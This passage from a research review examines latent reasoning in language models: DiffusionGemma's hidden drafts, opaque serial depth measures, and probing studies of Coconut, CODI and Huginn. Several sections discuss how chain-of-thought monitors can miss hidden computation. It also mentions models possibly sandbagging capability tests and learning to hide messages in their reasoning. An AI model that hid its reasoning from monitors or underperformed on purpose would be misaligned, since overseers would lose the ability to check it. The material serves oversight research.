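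|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 45.0 | 96.5 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |
| Average tokens written | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 4,371 | 3,882 |

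DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 speeds up its output by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. DiffusionGemma loses more accuracy on harder tasks. Its accuracy is about the same as Gemma 4's on GSM8K but 19 points lower on AIME.

The converted model can still write one token at a time, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods using the same weights. On AIME, switching from denoising to token-by-token writing recovers 15 of the 19 lost points, so most of the loss comes from how the model generates rather than from damage to what Gemma 4 had learned. Some of the loss may come from shorter reasoning, since the denoised answers average about 1,200 fewer tokens.

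The LLaDA column should be read with caution. Its 45.0 percent on GSM8K looks more like a problem with the test settings or the answer format than a lack of ability, because the older and much smaller LLaDA scored 78.6 percent after fine-tuning. LLaDA 2.1 Flash also beats Google DeepMind's model by 11 points on AIME, although Google DeepMind describes its model as well ahead of earlier open diffusion models. The speeds were measured on different hardware, with LLaDA running on eight newer processors and Mercury tested through its public service.

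DiffusionGemma's speed advantage holds on a server with few users. A pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one, because memory traffic limits the speed of both. On a busy server the extra arithmetic matters more, and Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests.

### Tasks where order matters

Revising from both directions should help most when the beginning of an answer depends on its end. Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking models for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o scored 82.7 percent forwards and 34.3 percent backwards, while LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4 percent. LLaDA's scores are much closer together, which fits a model without a built-in direction, but this is also largely because its forward score is low. On the backward task, it beat the ordinary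 Qwen2.5 7B by only 4 points.

Sudoku is a natural test too, since a digit in the last row can rule out one in the first. Before training on Sudoku, DiffusionGemma solved no puzzles, despite using about 41 passes on each. After its developers trained a small adapter on Sudoku, it solved 84.4 percent in about 11 passes. The ability to revise was evidently not enough without training on the task. The developers did not give Gemma 4 the same training, so this result doesn't show that diffusion suits Sudoku better than ordinary generation does.

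Single examples give clearer signs of the mechanism. In one, the models had to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but the answer changed to −15 as the reasoning took shape below it, and reached −25 by the fifth pass.

The report argues that the same ability should help with planning, but it includes no planning benchmark. Its closest tests are simulated customer-service tasks, where the model has to choose a series of actions. DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 in all three settings: 71.5 percent against 85.5 in retail, 69.0 against 76.0 for an airline and 28.1 against 43.0 in telecoms. These tasks run over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma cannot revise a step once its block is finished.

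### Reading DiffusionGemma's drafts

A monitor that reads only the finished text misses everything that happened during denoising. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined how much it misses. They work at Google DeepMind, which also built DiffusionGemma.

DiffusionGemma carries both the draft and a vector for each position from one pass to the next. The vector is a probability-weighted mixture of word embeddings, like the one the Pondering LM feeds back. A small network transforms this mixture and adds it to the draft token's embedding. The model can therefore carry forward several candidates for a position even though the draft shows only one token, or random noise.

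How serious this is depends on whether people can interpret the mixture. If they can't, opaque serial depth (the longest chain of steps that bypasses anything readable) covers all 48 possible passes and is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. Typical runs stop after 12 to 16 passes, which cuts the depth to roughly a third of that. If people can read the drafts and mixtures, the chain ends after every pass and the depth is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

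Engels and colleagues therefore tried limiting the vector to a short list of words. At every pass and position, they kept only the candidates with a probability above 3 percent and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, so its performance on these tasks did not depend on whatever else the vectors contain. Keeping the top eight candidates instead also worked.

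Engels and colleagues then checked what the surviving candidates were, using 800 real user prompts. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away, or was among the 50 words most similar to such a token. With the 3 percent threshold, more than 85 percent of candidates were explained even in the first passes. The definition is generous, but at any position it admits only about 1,000 of the 262,000 words in the vocabulary. Chance therefore can't explain the result, though common words will sometimes match by accident. When the top eight candidates were kept instead, many in late passes had no connection to the final text. By then the model was nearly certain of one word and the other seven were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that those seven carried information.

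*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, strengthens the case by reporting that a single candidate per position is mostly enough when the sampler uses 96 passes and a stricter limit on uncertainty. With the standard settings, cutting the list to one candidate had made the model repeat itself, which looked like a loss of reasoning ability.

The same post describes rare tasks in which the mixture affects the answer. In one, the model had to choose a letter and then write the one three places later, and it was about to write G and J. When the researchers added some probability for H at the first position, while keeping G the most likely, the second position switched from J to K one pass later. The model also responded to several added letters at once, which means it was computing with alternatives that the draft did not show, although a list of the candidates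 would have revealed them.

The candidates at each pass do not by themselves show how the model used them. In one test, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute later terms, and replaced it once those had settled, leaving no sign of the 3 in the finished text. In another test, the draft held two versions at once, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer and all the following words shifted by one place. The researchers conclude in their post *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that the model's procedures remain harder to follow than those of comparable ordinary models.

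Readers can also mistake the order in which the model worked. According to the Alignment Forum follow-up, DiffusionGemma often settles the answer to an easy problem before the reasoning printed above it, and replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens then rarely changes the answer. On harder problems, the model settles the answer after the reasoning, and the answer depends on that reasoning. An ordinary model can also justify an answer it has already reached, but it has to write the justification first, so the text can still affect the answer.

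Engels and colleagues directly compared how well both models can be monitored, using tests in which another model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and the response. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the question, and the monitor has to determine whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor looks for a theorem that any correct solution must use. The monitor did about equally well with both models, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less and shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

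This result is encouraging but limited. Only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. The only dataset on deception was excluded because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it, so the study did not test whether a monitor would catch the model lying. The answers also ran over many blocks, and each finished block is readable text that the next one builds on. Nobody has measured how well monitoring works on problems that the model solves inside a single block, where the hidden revisions matter most. Larger blocks would let more of the reasoning happen inside one block.

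The readability of the mixtures also depends on choices that a developer could change. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from word embeddings and inherits its behavior from a model trained on text. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, could make the vectors much harder to interpret. FLaRe's thoughts are already harder to interpret because they are not mixtures of words, and people need a trained decoder to read them.

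Even when a thought decodes into readable text, that text may not describe what determines the answer. Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a question, then gave the model the original question with the thought it had produced for the changed one. The answer followed the inserted thought in 37 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for written reasoning. Many of the thoughts were wrong even before the swap. Among pairs where the model could answer both versions, the answer followed the inserted thought in 76 percent of cases. That rate was 91 percent before the final training stage, which also made the answers more accurate.

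A developer could log DiffusionGemma's intermediate drafts and give them to the monitor. Even if the log holds only the top candidate at each position, twelve passes over a block of 256 positions produce 3,072 tokens, which makes the monitor's input twelve times as long. Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out candidates that repeat or resemble the final text, but they leave open whether a monitor would catch more with the remaining candidates.

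## Calculating how many unread sequential steps a model can take

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduced the measure that Engels and colleagues later used to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted something more exact than a count of layers, since there is no agreed definition of a layer. A normalisation step, for instance, might or might not count as one.

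### Counting steps in a circuit

The calculation treats a network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that run in parallel count as one step, so the circuit can sum *n* numbers in log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, by repeatedly adding them in pairs.

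A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 sequential steps. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1). The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2).

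Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path

The circuit's size must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, so published figures come from a circuit that someone has written out, and the true depth may be lower.

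Researchers calculate opaque serial depth by marking a model's interpretable bottlenecks, the points where people can read the information passing through, and measuring the longest path between them. In an ordinary model, every written token is a bottleneck, so the longest unread path is one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to check whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of that point. The other is to look at what training rewarded. People can probably understand the contents if training pushed them to imitate human text or to look good to people, and pushed only weakly in other directions. Neither test is a formal definition, and the choice of which points count as readable can change the result a hundredfold.

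### Redwood's test for a readable point

Redwood Research published a more specific version in September 2026, which a developer can apply before training a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, issued a revised text in November with the same formula. They call the result natural-language-separated depth. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

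- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, or that have a clear meaning of their own, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data.

Training also must not backpropagate through the point, because many small adjustments could turn its contents into a code that only the next layer can interpret. Sampling a word normally prevents this backpropagation.

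Continuous thoughts don't meet the conditions because a hidden state can take values that match no token, and because Coconut's training backpropagates through them. Abstract tokens don't meet them because the new symbols acquired no meaning during pretraining. The third condition rules out schemes in which a developer translates each hidden state into a long passage of text and back, so that the text looks readable but only encodes the vector.

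Token mixtures are the disputed case. Redwood rejects them because the model never received a sum of several word embeddings in pretraining, and such a sum has no clear equivalent in language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept them because they consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. They also cite evidence that only a few of the possible reasoning paths matter in practice. In experiments, DiffusionGemma worked just as well with a short list of candidate words, which supports their view for that model. But such experiments require a trained model, and Redwood wants an answer earlier.

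Redwood also defines circuits differently. Each operation can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ operations. The circuit must behave like the model, so a shallower model that only matches the original's benchmark scores does not count.

### The calculation

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden size *d* and a text of *S* tokens, Redwood gives the approximation

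depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Suppose a model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Most of the steps in a layer come from adding up long lists of numbers. Three of these sums run over the hidden state and take 13 steps each. A fourth runs over the MLP, which the formula assumes to be four times as wide, and takes 15. Matching a query to a key of 128 numbers takes 7, and combining values from the whole context takes 17. Another 8 steps cover the remaining operations. The total is 86 per layer, and 60 × 86 = 5,160.

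Each of these steps is about as small as an addition, so the model can take fewer than 5,160 steps of reasoning. In the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5, the intermediate results 21 and 42 were about 8 percent of the layers apart. At that rate, doubling a number would take around 400 of these steps.

The table applies the formula to several designs built from the same 60 layers.

| Design | Longest unread path | Depth |
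|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, written reasoning of any length | 1 pass | 5,160 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 4 passes | 20,640 |
| 100 continuous thoughts | 100 passes | 516,000 |
| Hidden state fed back beside 10,000 written tokens | 10,000 passes | 51.6 million |

(The figure for continuous thoughts leaves out the pass that begins the answer.)

Among open models that reason in text, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. The looped design exceeds that by about a fifth, and the continuous thoughts reach 30 times that depth. Looping does not always make a model unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice are no deeper than 120 ordinary layers. But depth has so far grown slowly, rising in open models with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and parameters grow with its square root, depth rises by a factor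 of 5^(1/8), or 1.22, each year. Looping a model four times would add about seven years of growth at that rate.

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has a width of 5,280 and 132 effective layers at 32 loops. With a context of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives 132 × 81 = 10,692, and at 64 loops it gives 21,060. Both figures leave out the small matrix that merges the input into each loop. A user can therefore take the model past the ceiling by changing only the number of loops, which is why Redwood would track the maximum depth that a developer uses in practice.

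Figures from different methods are not comparable, as the Gemma 3 family illustrates. The last column applies Redwood's formula to the published dimensions.

| Model | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | Their automatic calculator | Redwood's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 | 1,976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 | 2,788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 | 3,936 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 | 5,332 |

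Brown-Cohen and colleagues count many operations separately, while Redwood uses larger operations that can merge them or run them in parallel. Redwood's detailed calculation for the 1B model gives 1,954, close to the formula's result. The automatic calculator takes a model's code and runs in seconds, but it misses shortcuts and overestimates the hand-calculated depth by 27 to 29 percent.

The calculator also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, far below the depth of Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary models of similar size. Much of the difference arises because this model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so adding layers would remove that advantage.

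Redwood recommends reporting the depth of a secret architecture as a multiple of a known model's depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a rougher comparison for Astra, saying that the depth of its computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This doesn't give an absolute number, because GPT-4's architecture is also secret. Redwood thinks OpenAI's other recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

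### Shared caches, compressed memories and drafts

The depth of a looped model can grow with the length of its text if the loops share a cache. Huginn can run with four cache slots, where later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. After 32 loops, the slot that loop 1 used holds the keys and values from loop 29. The next token reads them in its first loop, so it builds on a result that already took 28 loops of four layers each. Each token can therefore add 112 layer steps, and 1,000 tokens can add 112,000, along a path that doesn't pass through any written word. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count this design's depth as proportional to the number of tokens. Developers who report the depth of a looped model need to say how its cache works.

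For recurrent networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth on the order of (*L* + *T*) × log₂ *d*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Each move along an unread path goes up one layer or across to the next token, so a path has at most *L* + *T* moves. With the dimensions of the worked example, the depth is about 1.7 million steps. The bound suits memories with nonlinear updates, because a circuit has to compute those updates one after another.

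Linear memories add far fewer sequential steps, because a circuit can merge their updates in pairs and finish 131,072 of them in 17 rounds. In Mamba, merging two updates takes one multiplication and one addition for each number, so all 17 rounds take about 34 steps. A DeltaNet merge multiplies two matrices, which requires sums of 128 terms. Each round therefore takes about nine steps, for a total of roughly 150. By this simple count, the DeltaNet memory alone is deeper than an ordinary 86-step layer. Redwood also estimates a somewhat higher overhead for DeltaNet than for Mamba.

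If a system saves an unreadable memory between sessions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call its depth unbounded. Redwood would count the longest chain of memories that the system actually passes on.

LLaDA carries only tokens and blanks from one pass to the next, so both methods give it the depth of a single pass. DiffusionGemma also carries vectors, which Redwood counts as unread. If the 60-layer model refined a draft this way for 12 passes, its depth would be 61,920. Even for drafts made only of tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require training to score the draft after one pass. If training scored only the result of several passes, it would also shape the intermediate drafts to be useful to later passes, whether or not people could follow them.

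Redwood suspects that token drafts will still be harder to follow than text written in order. It considers an extra limit on how much a model may write in one pass, which would allow a sentence but not 10,000 tokens.

### Where the count misleads

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that depth can come from operations that do no reasoning. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run takes 100 steps, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. Because the procedure handles so few numbers and has no learned parameters, Redwood attributes this total to a flaw in its definition. If the definition allowed larger operations, a circuit could do the whole rescaling in one step, but it could also compress learned parts of the network into single steps unless the definition treated the weights as inputs.

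The rescaling accounts for only part of DeepSeek's extra depth. Redwood reports that leaving it out shortens the longest path by 25 percent, so at least 9,150 steps remain. A standard 61-layer model with the dimensions in the worked example would have about 5,250.

Kimi K3 is harder to dismiss because its extra depth comes from a memory that contributes to the model's answers. Redwood still finds it less worrying than a model that reached the same depth with more layers. A step spent merging memory updates presumably does less than a step in a new layer, but the formula counts them equally. Redwood suggests weighting each path by the amount of computation along it, but has not worked out how.

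The longest path also leaves out most of the unread computation in a group of agents that exchange hidden states. For such systems, Redwood also proposes counting the total operations that agents perform without readable text between them.

Redwood's measure doesn't account for how later training changes the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into unreadable fragments, the model in the worked example still has a depth of 5,160. Redwood accepts this because developers need the figure before training. It also worries that requiring clean English would encourage developers to train the text to look clean, which might make it less honest. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' training test, enough reinforcement learning could disqualify the text, and the depth of a 1,000-token answer would then jump from 5,160 to more than 5 million. Neither version can represent text that gradually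 becomes harder to read.

A shallow model might also learn from a deep model's outputs. Redwood warns that the shallow model could then pick up skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, without any change in its measured depth.

The largest gap is between the depth a model has and the depth it uses. The model from Huginn's failed second training run could loop as many times as the final one, but it had learned to ignore the results of earlier loops. Coconut's thoughts add several passes to the unread path, yet removing them barely changed its accuracy on ProsQA. A high step count therefore shows only that long unread reasoning is possible, while a low one is more informative because it limits what the model can do between readable points. Even a low count doesn't show how many steps a harmful plan would need.

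### Measuring what a model solves without writing

A more direct approach is to forbid written reasoning and see which problems a model can still solve. Redwood Research tried this with easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately. It expressed the results as a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. For the human times, Redwood used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the median participant in the AIME maths competition would take. It found these estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people.

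*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimated such horizons for leading models and examined how depth affects them in open models. A model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If this ratio held, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, and quadrupling them would make it nearly 40 times as long.

That extrapolation probably overstates the effect of depth. One of the researchers has since said that the experiments on open models had several confounders and that the team is not very confident in the exact number. Model size is an obvious possible confounder. On Redwood's trend for open models, a model 1.3 times as deep has nearly three times as many active parameters, and a larger model can also store more facts and learn more shortcuts. It is hard to separate these effects from that of depth by comparing released models.

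The horizon also depends on how hard testers try to bring out the ability. A model may fail because it can't solve a problem in one pass, or because it doesn't put much effort into answering immediately. Fine-tuning on similar problems would help distinguish these causes, but Redwood points out that extensive fine-tuning could teach the model new skills. With too little, the model might underperform, perhaps deliberately. Testers can measure the horizon only after the model is trained, so it can't guide the choice of architecture as a depth calculation can. Redwood's plan for what companies should disclose lists no-CoT capability as an additional or alternative measure.

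The effect of loops on the horizon is even less certain. The depth formula treats another loop of 60 layers like 60 new layers, but new layers add weights, which can store facts and learn different operations. In experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, loops helped reasoning more than recall, which fits this difference. Four loops would therefore probably lengthen the horizon less than four times as many layers would, except on tasks that mostly repeat one small operation. A better test would measure the horizon of a single looped model at several loop counts within its training range. Because the weights would stay the same, this would separate the effect of depth from that of size.

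## Testing whether hidden states can be read and whether they matter

To learn what a model is computing, researchers have to examine its hidden states, because neither a depth calculation nor a test without written steps shows this. They can decode a state into words, train a probe to predict a known step from it, or change the state and see whether the answer changes. The tests get stronger in that order, though each can lead to a false conclusion.

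### What each test can establish

In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, someone spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the task is to find the total time. The written solution has two intermediate results, 30 and 40, which add up to 70 minutes.

The logit lens reads a hidden state through the model's output layer. If a thought decodes to "30", the model may have used 30 to reach 70, or it may have computed 30 and then reached 70 without using it. The lens can also miss a value, because a state that decodes to nonsense may hold 30 in a form that only the next layers can use.

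A probe is a small model, often just a linear map, that researchers train to predict a reasoning step from the hidden state. It can find information that the output layer misses, but it may also compute part of the answer itself. If a state encodes 30 and 40 but the model has not yet added them, a linear probe can learn to add them and output 70. Researchers can guard against this by training the same probe on a model that lacks the supposed reasoning mechanism.

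An intervention removes a state or replaces it with another. Suppose a model is solving a problem whose answer is 70, and its latent thoughts are replaced with those from a problem whose answer is 90. If the model then answers 90, the thoughts must carry something that determines the answer. If it still answers 70, the thoughts may still matter, because the model may have a second way to reach the answer. A changed answer can also mislead, because a vector unlike any that occurred in training may simply make the model fail.

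### Whether Coconut and CODI need their thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with each method, then made the models answer after zero to five thoughts instead of the usual six. On the logic tasks ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps before their answers settled. On arithmetic problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, the latent models needed some of their thoughts.

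They also trained models to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent thoughts, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic tasks, Coconut's thoughts then added nothing, and CODI's changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On arithmetic, thoughts beat immediate answers by 5.9 points in one of the four models, while in the other three the difference ranged from 2.4 points worse to 0.9 points better. Written steps beat thoughts in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Learning three modes at once may have weakened the latent one. But removing the thoughts from a model trained only to answer after six of them may overstate their usefulness, because the model has never practiced answering without them.

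Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from models trained separately for arithmetic. They included a control that went through Coconut's training stages with pause tokens in place of thoughts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | GPT-2, with thoughts or pauses | GPT-2, without | Llama 3.2 1B, with | Llama 3.2 1B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
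| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model with pause tokens lost most of its accuracy when the pauses were removed, although it had no fed-back states. Pauses allow extra parallel computation, and the model had learned to expect them. A drop in accuracy after removing continuous thoughts is therefore weak evidence that a model was reasoning in them.

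Removing the latent thoughts even helped one GPT-2 version of Coconut, trained with mixed stages, whose score rose from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. The mixture probably included the stage in which the model writes out every step, so the model may have gone back to written reasoning. Tests that remove thoughts should therefore check what the model writes in their place.

Copying states between questions gives better evidence. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts did almost nothing, while copying the states at the question's own tokens strongly restored the first answer. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together had a strong effect in the GPT-2 versions of both Coconut and CODI. With Llama, it worked for CODI but had a negligible effect for Coconut.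 CODI on arithmetic is therefore the best-supported case of thoughts affecting the answer.

Thoughts that a model doesn't need can still influence its answers. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in Coconut's thoughts to which the answer was most sensitive. Deleting these directions left accuracy unchanged, but amplifying them strongly flipped answers more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence comes in degrees, and that calling a thought "used" or "unused" hides this.

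*Do Latent Tokens Think?*, an earlier and more critical study by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), swapped reasoning between questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points and changed 53 to 75 percent of the answers. Swapping Coconut's five latent thoughts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points and altered only 8 to 23 percent of the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe these thoughts as placeholders that hide a reliance on shortcuts.

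The swap shows that the thoughts' content hardly mattered on MMLU. But MMLU relies heavily on recalled facts, and the models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, where thoughts are mostly unnecessary. So the result is weak evidence about arithmetic, where Aswal and colleagues found a real effect.

### Decoding steps from continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded thoughts only on arithmetic, because there is little point in interpreting thoughts that a model doesn't need. They took the ten highest-scoring words for each thought and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution in which the numbers used in each step appeared before its result. In the crossword problem, the top words of Coconut's thoughts included 30, then 40, then 70.

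For correctly answered problems, this search found a valid solution in 93 percent of cases for Coconut on GPT-2 and in 65 to 71 percent for the other three models. The search could take numbers from the question. Without them, the rate falls to 65 percent for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8 and 17 percent for the other three, because those models encode mainly the results of steps and not the numbers that go into them. A search for solutions to five other problems of the same length found at least one in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, so chance can't explain the matches.

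A correct solution also turned up for 24 to 36 percent of the problems the models got wrong, so a readable solution doesn't guarantee that the model followed it.

In practice, a monitor won't know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the top-ranked number in each thought, guess which calculation produced it, and test the guess by changing the question. If 3 crosswords become 4, a thought that encodes 10 × 3 = 30 should now decode to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method recovered a complete calculation for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67 percent when it had to pass all three. Wrong answers yielded far fewer complete calculations, so a missing step might warn of an error. Coconut on Llama was up to 49 points harder to read than on GPT-2.

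This test shows that a thought tracks the calculation, but not that the answer depends on the thought, because changing the question also changes every other route to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this limitation. They also warn that both methods learned from written solutions, and that a model that developed latent reasoning during pretraining might be harder to read.

The controls used by Aswal and colleagues also cast doubt on whether feeding hidden states back produces the patterns found in latent-reasoning models. Their pause-token model doesn't feed hidden states back, yet in GPT-2 its positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's thoughts did. On ProsQA, the same control reproduced the pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as a breadth-first search in Coconut, in which probability concentrates on the points that lead to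 the target. The staged training is a more likely source of these patterns.

### Evidence for structured steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do find organised reasoning in continuous thoughts. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, they trained a linear map from these thoughts to the hidden states a model has when it writes out the same steps. The mapped thoughts matched those states far better than the unmapped ones did, and for 38 percent of steps the highest-scoring word was correct. The researchers describe the thoughts as faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

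Chang and colleagues' interventions support a weaker claim. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Small edits to an early thought changed 21.5 or 24.1 percent, depending on the method, but both methods aimed the edit at the correct answer. These results show that a thought can steer the model, but not that the model had stored a reasoning step there. They also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts between problems and report that this transferred a "reasoning plan", but only 2.5 percent of answers changed, compared with 95 percent when they transplanted written reasoning.

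*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* reports a more convincing test, which uses pairs of graph problems that differ only in their links at a chosen depth. The researchers replaced one latent state with the matching state from the other problem, left the original question in place and let the model compute its remaining thoughts. If the thoughts carry out a search, the model should then give the other problem's answer, which damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. This happened strongly in one of the three variants tested, called Bottleneck-latent, and the researchers conclude that this variant may perform a soft forward search.

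Some latent-reasoning models probably learn structured steps, but whether a model does depends on its design and the task, so a demonstration in one model is weak evidence about another.

### Chess and the role of the weights

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to make better use of its continuous thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tests this on a chess model based on Qwen3-14B that has four such thoughts. Reinforcement learning raised the model's share of legal moves from 48 to 61 percent. Kshirsagar then replaced or removed the thoughts in five ways, before and after this training, and scored each version and the unaltered model on the same 100 positions. The 58 percent in the first row comes from a repeat run of the model after reinforcement learning.

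| What fills the four thought positions | Legal moves before (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of the same size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with noise showed that their content made no difference. Performance collapsed with zeros because the model had never encountered that input, so a test using only zeros would have wrongly suggested that the thoughts were essential. With ten times as many positions, removing the thoughts slightly reduced the finished model's performance, but replacing them with the fixed vector or noise still had no measurable effect.

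Kshirsagar credits the improvement to the weights. Reinforcement learning changes only the weights, so the substantive claim is that the improvement does not depend on what the thoughts contain. The experiment supports that claim for this model, but the result may not extend far. The model still wrote three sections of analysis in words between its thoughts and its move, and any useful reasoning about the board could have happened there. It also played weakly throughout, choosing the chess engine's preferred move only 9 or 10 percent of the time. A model that had learned to calculate moves in its thoughts might give a different result.

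### What Huginn's states decode to between loops

Looped models pose a different decoding problem because they run the same layers many times, and the output layer may properly decode only some of the resulting states. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, with 16 loops and no written steps. They decoded its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes each state through Huginn's last two layers.

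The two lenses gave very different readings of the same states. After the first of the four looped layers, the logit lens produced mostly numbers, while the coda lens produced general words such as "answer". After the last looped layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. A researcher using only one lens could have concluded that one of these states was meaningless.

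Lu and colleagues then tracked the intermediate and final results through the loops for 67 sums that Huginn had solved. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become prominent before the final one. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks at around the sixth loop, which could mean the model was revising its answer, but nobody tested this. On GSM8K without written steps, accuracy rose only from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, and then levelled off. Lu and colleagues see little evidence of a latent chain of thought, though they don't rule one out.

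*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. It tracks the probabilities of multiple-choice answers through 30 loops. Huginn typically spread its probability over several options, favoured one, then settled on it or switched to another. It switched in 32 percent of cases, mostly away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and the study reports that switching improved accuracy by 34 percent. Replacing the wrong options with less plausible ones shortened the exploration by 54 percent.

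A small student project, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, gives an example of such a change. When Huginn was given 732 + 359, its top prediction for the third digit of the answer was 0 through loop 22 and the correct 9 from loop 23 onwards, so with 16 loops it would have written the wrong digit.

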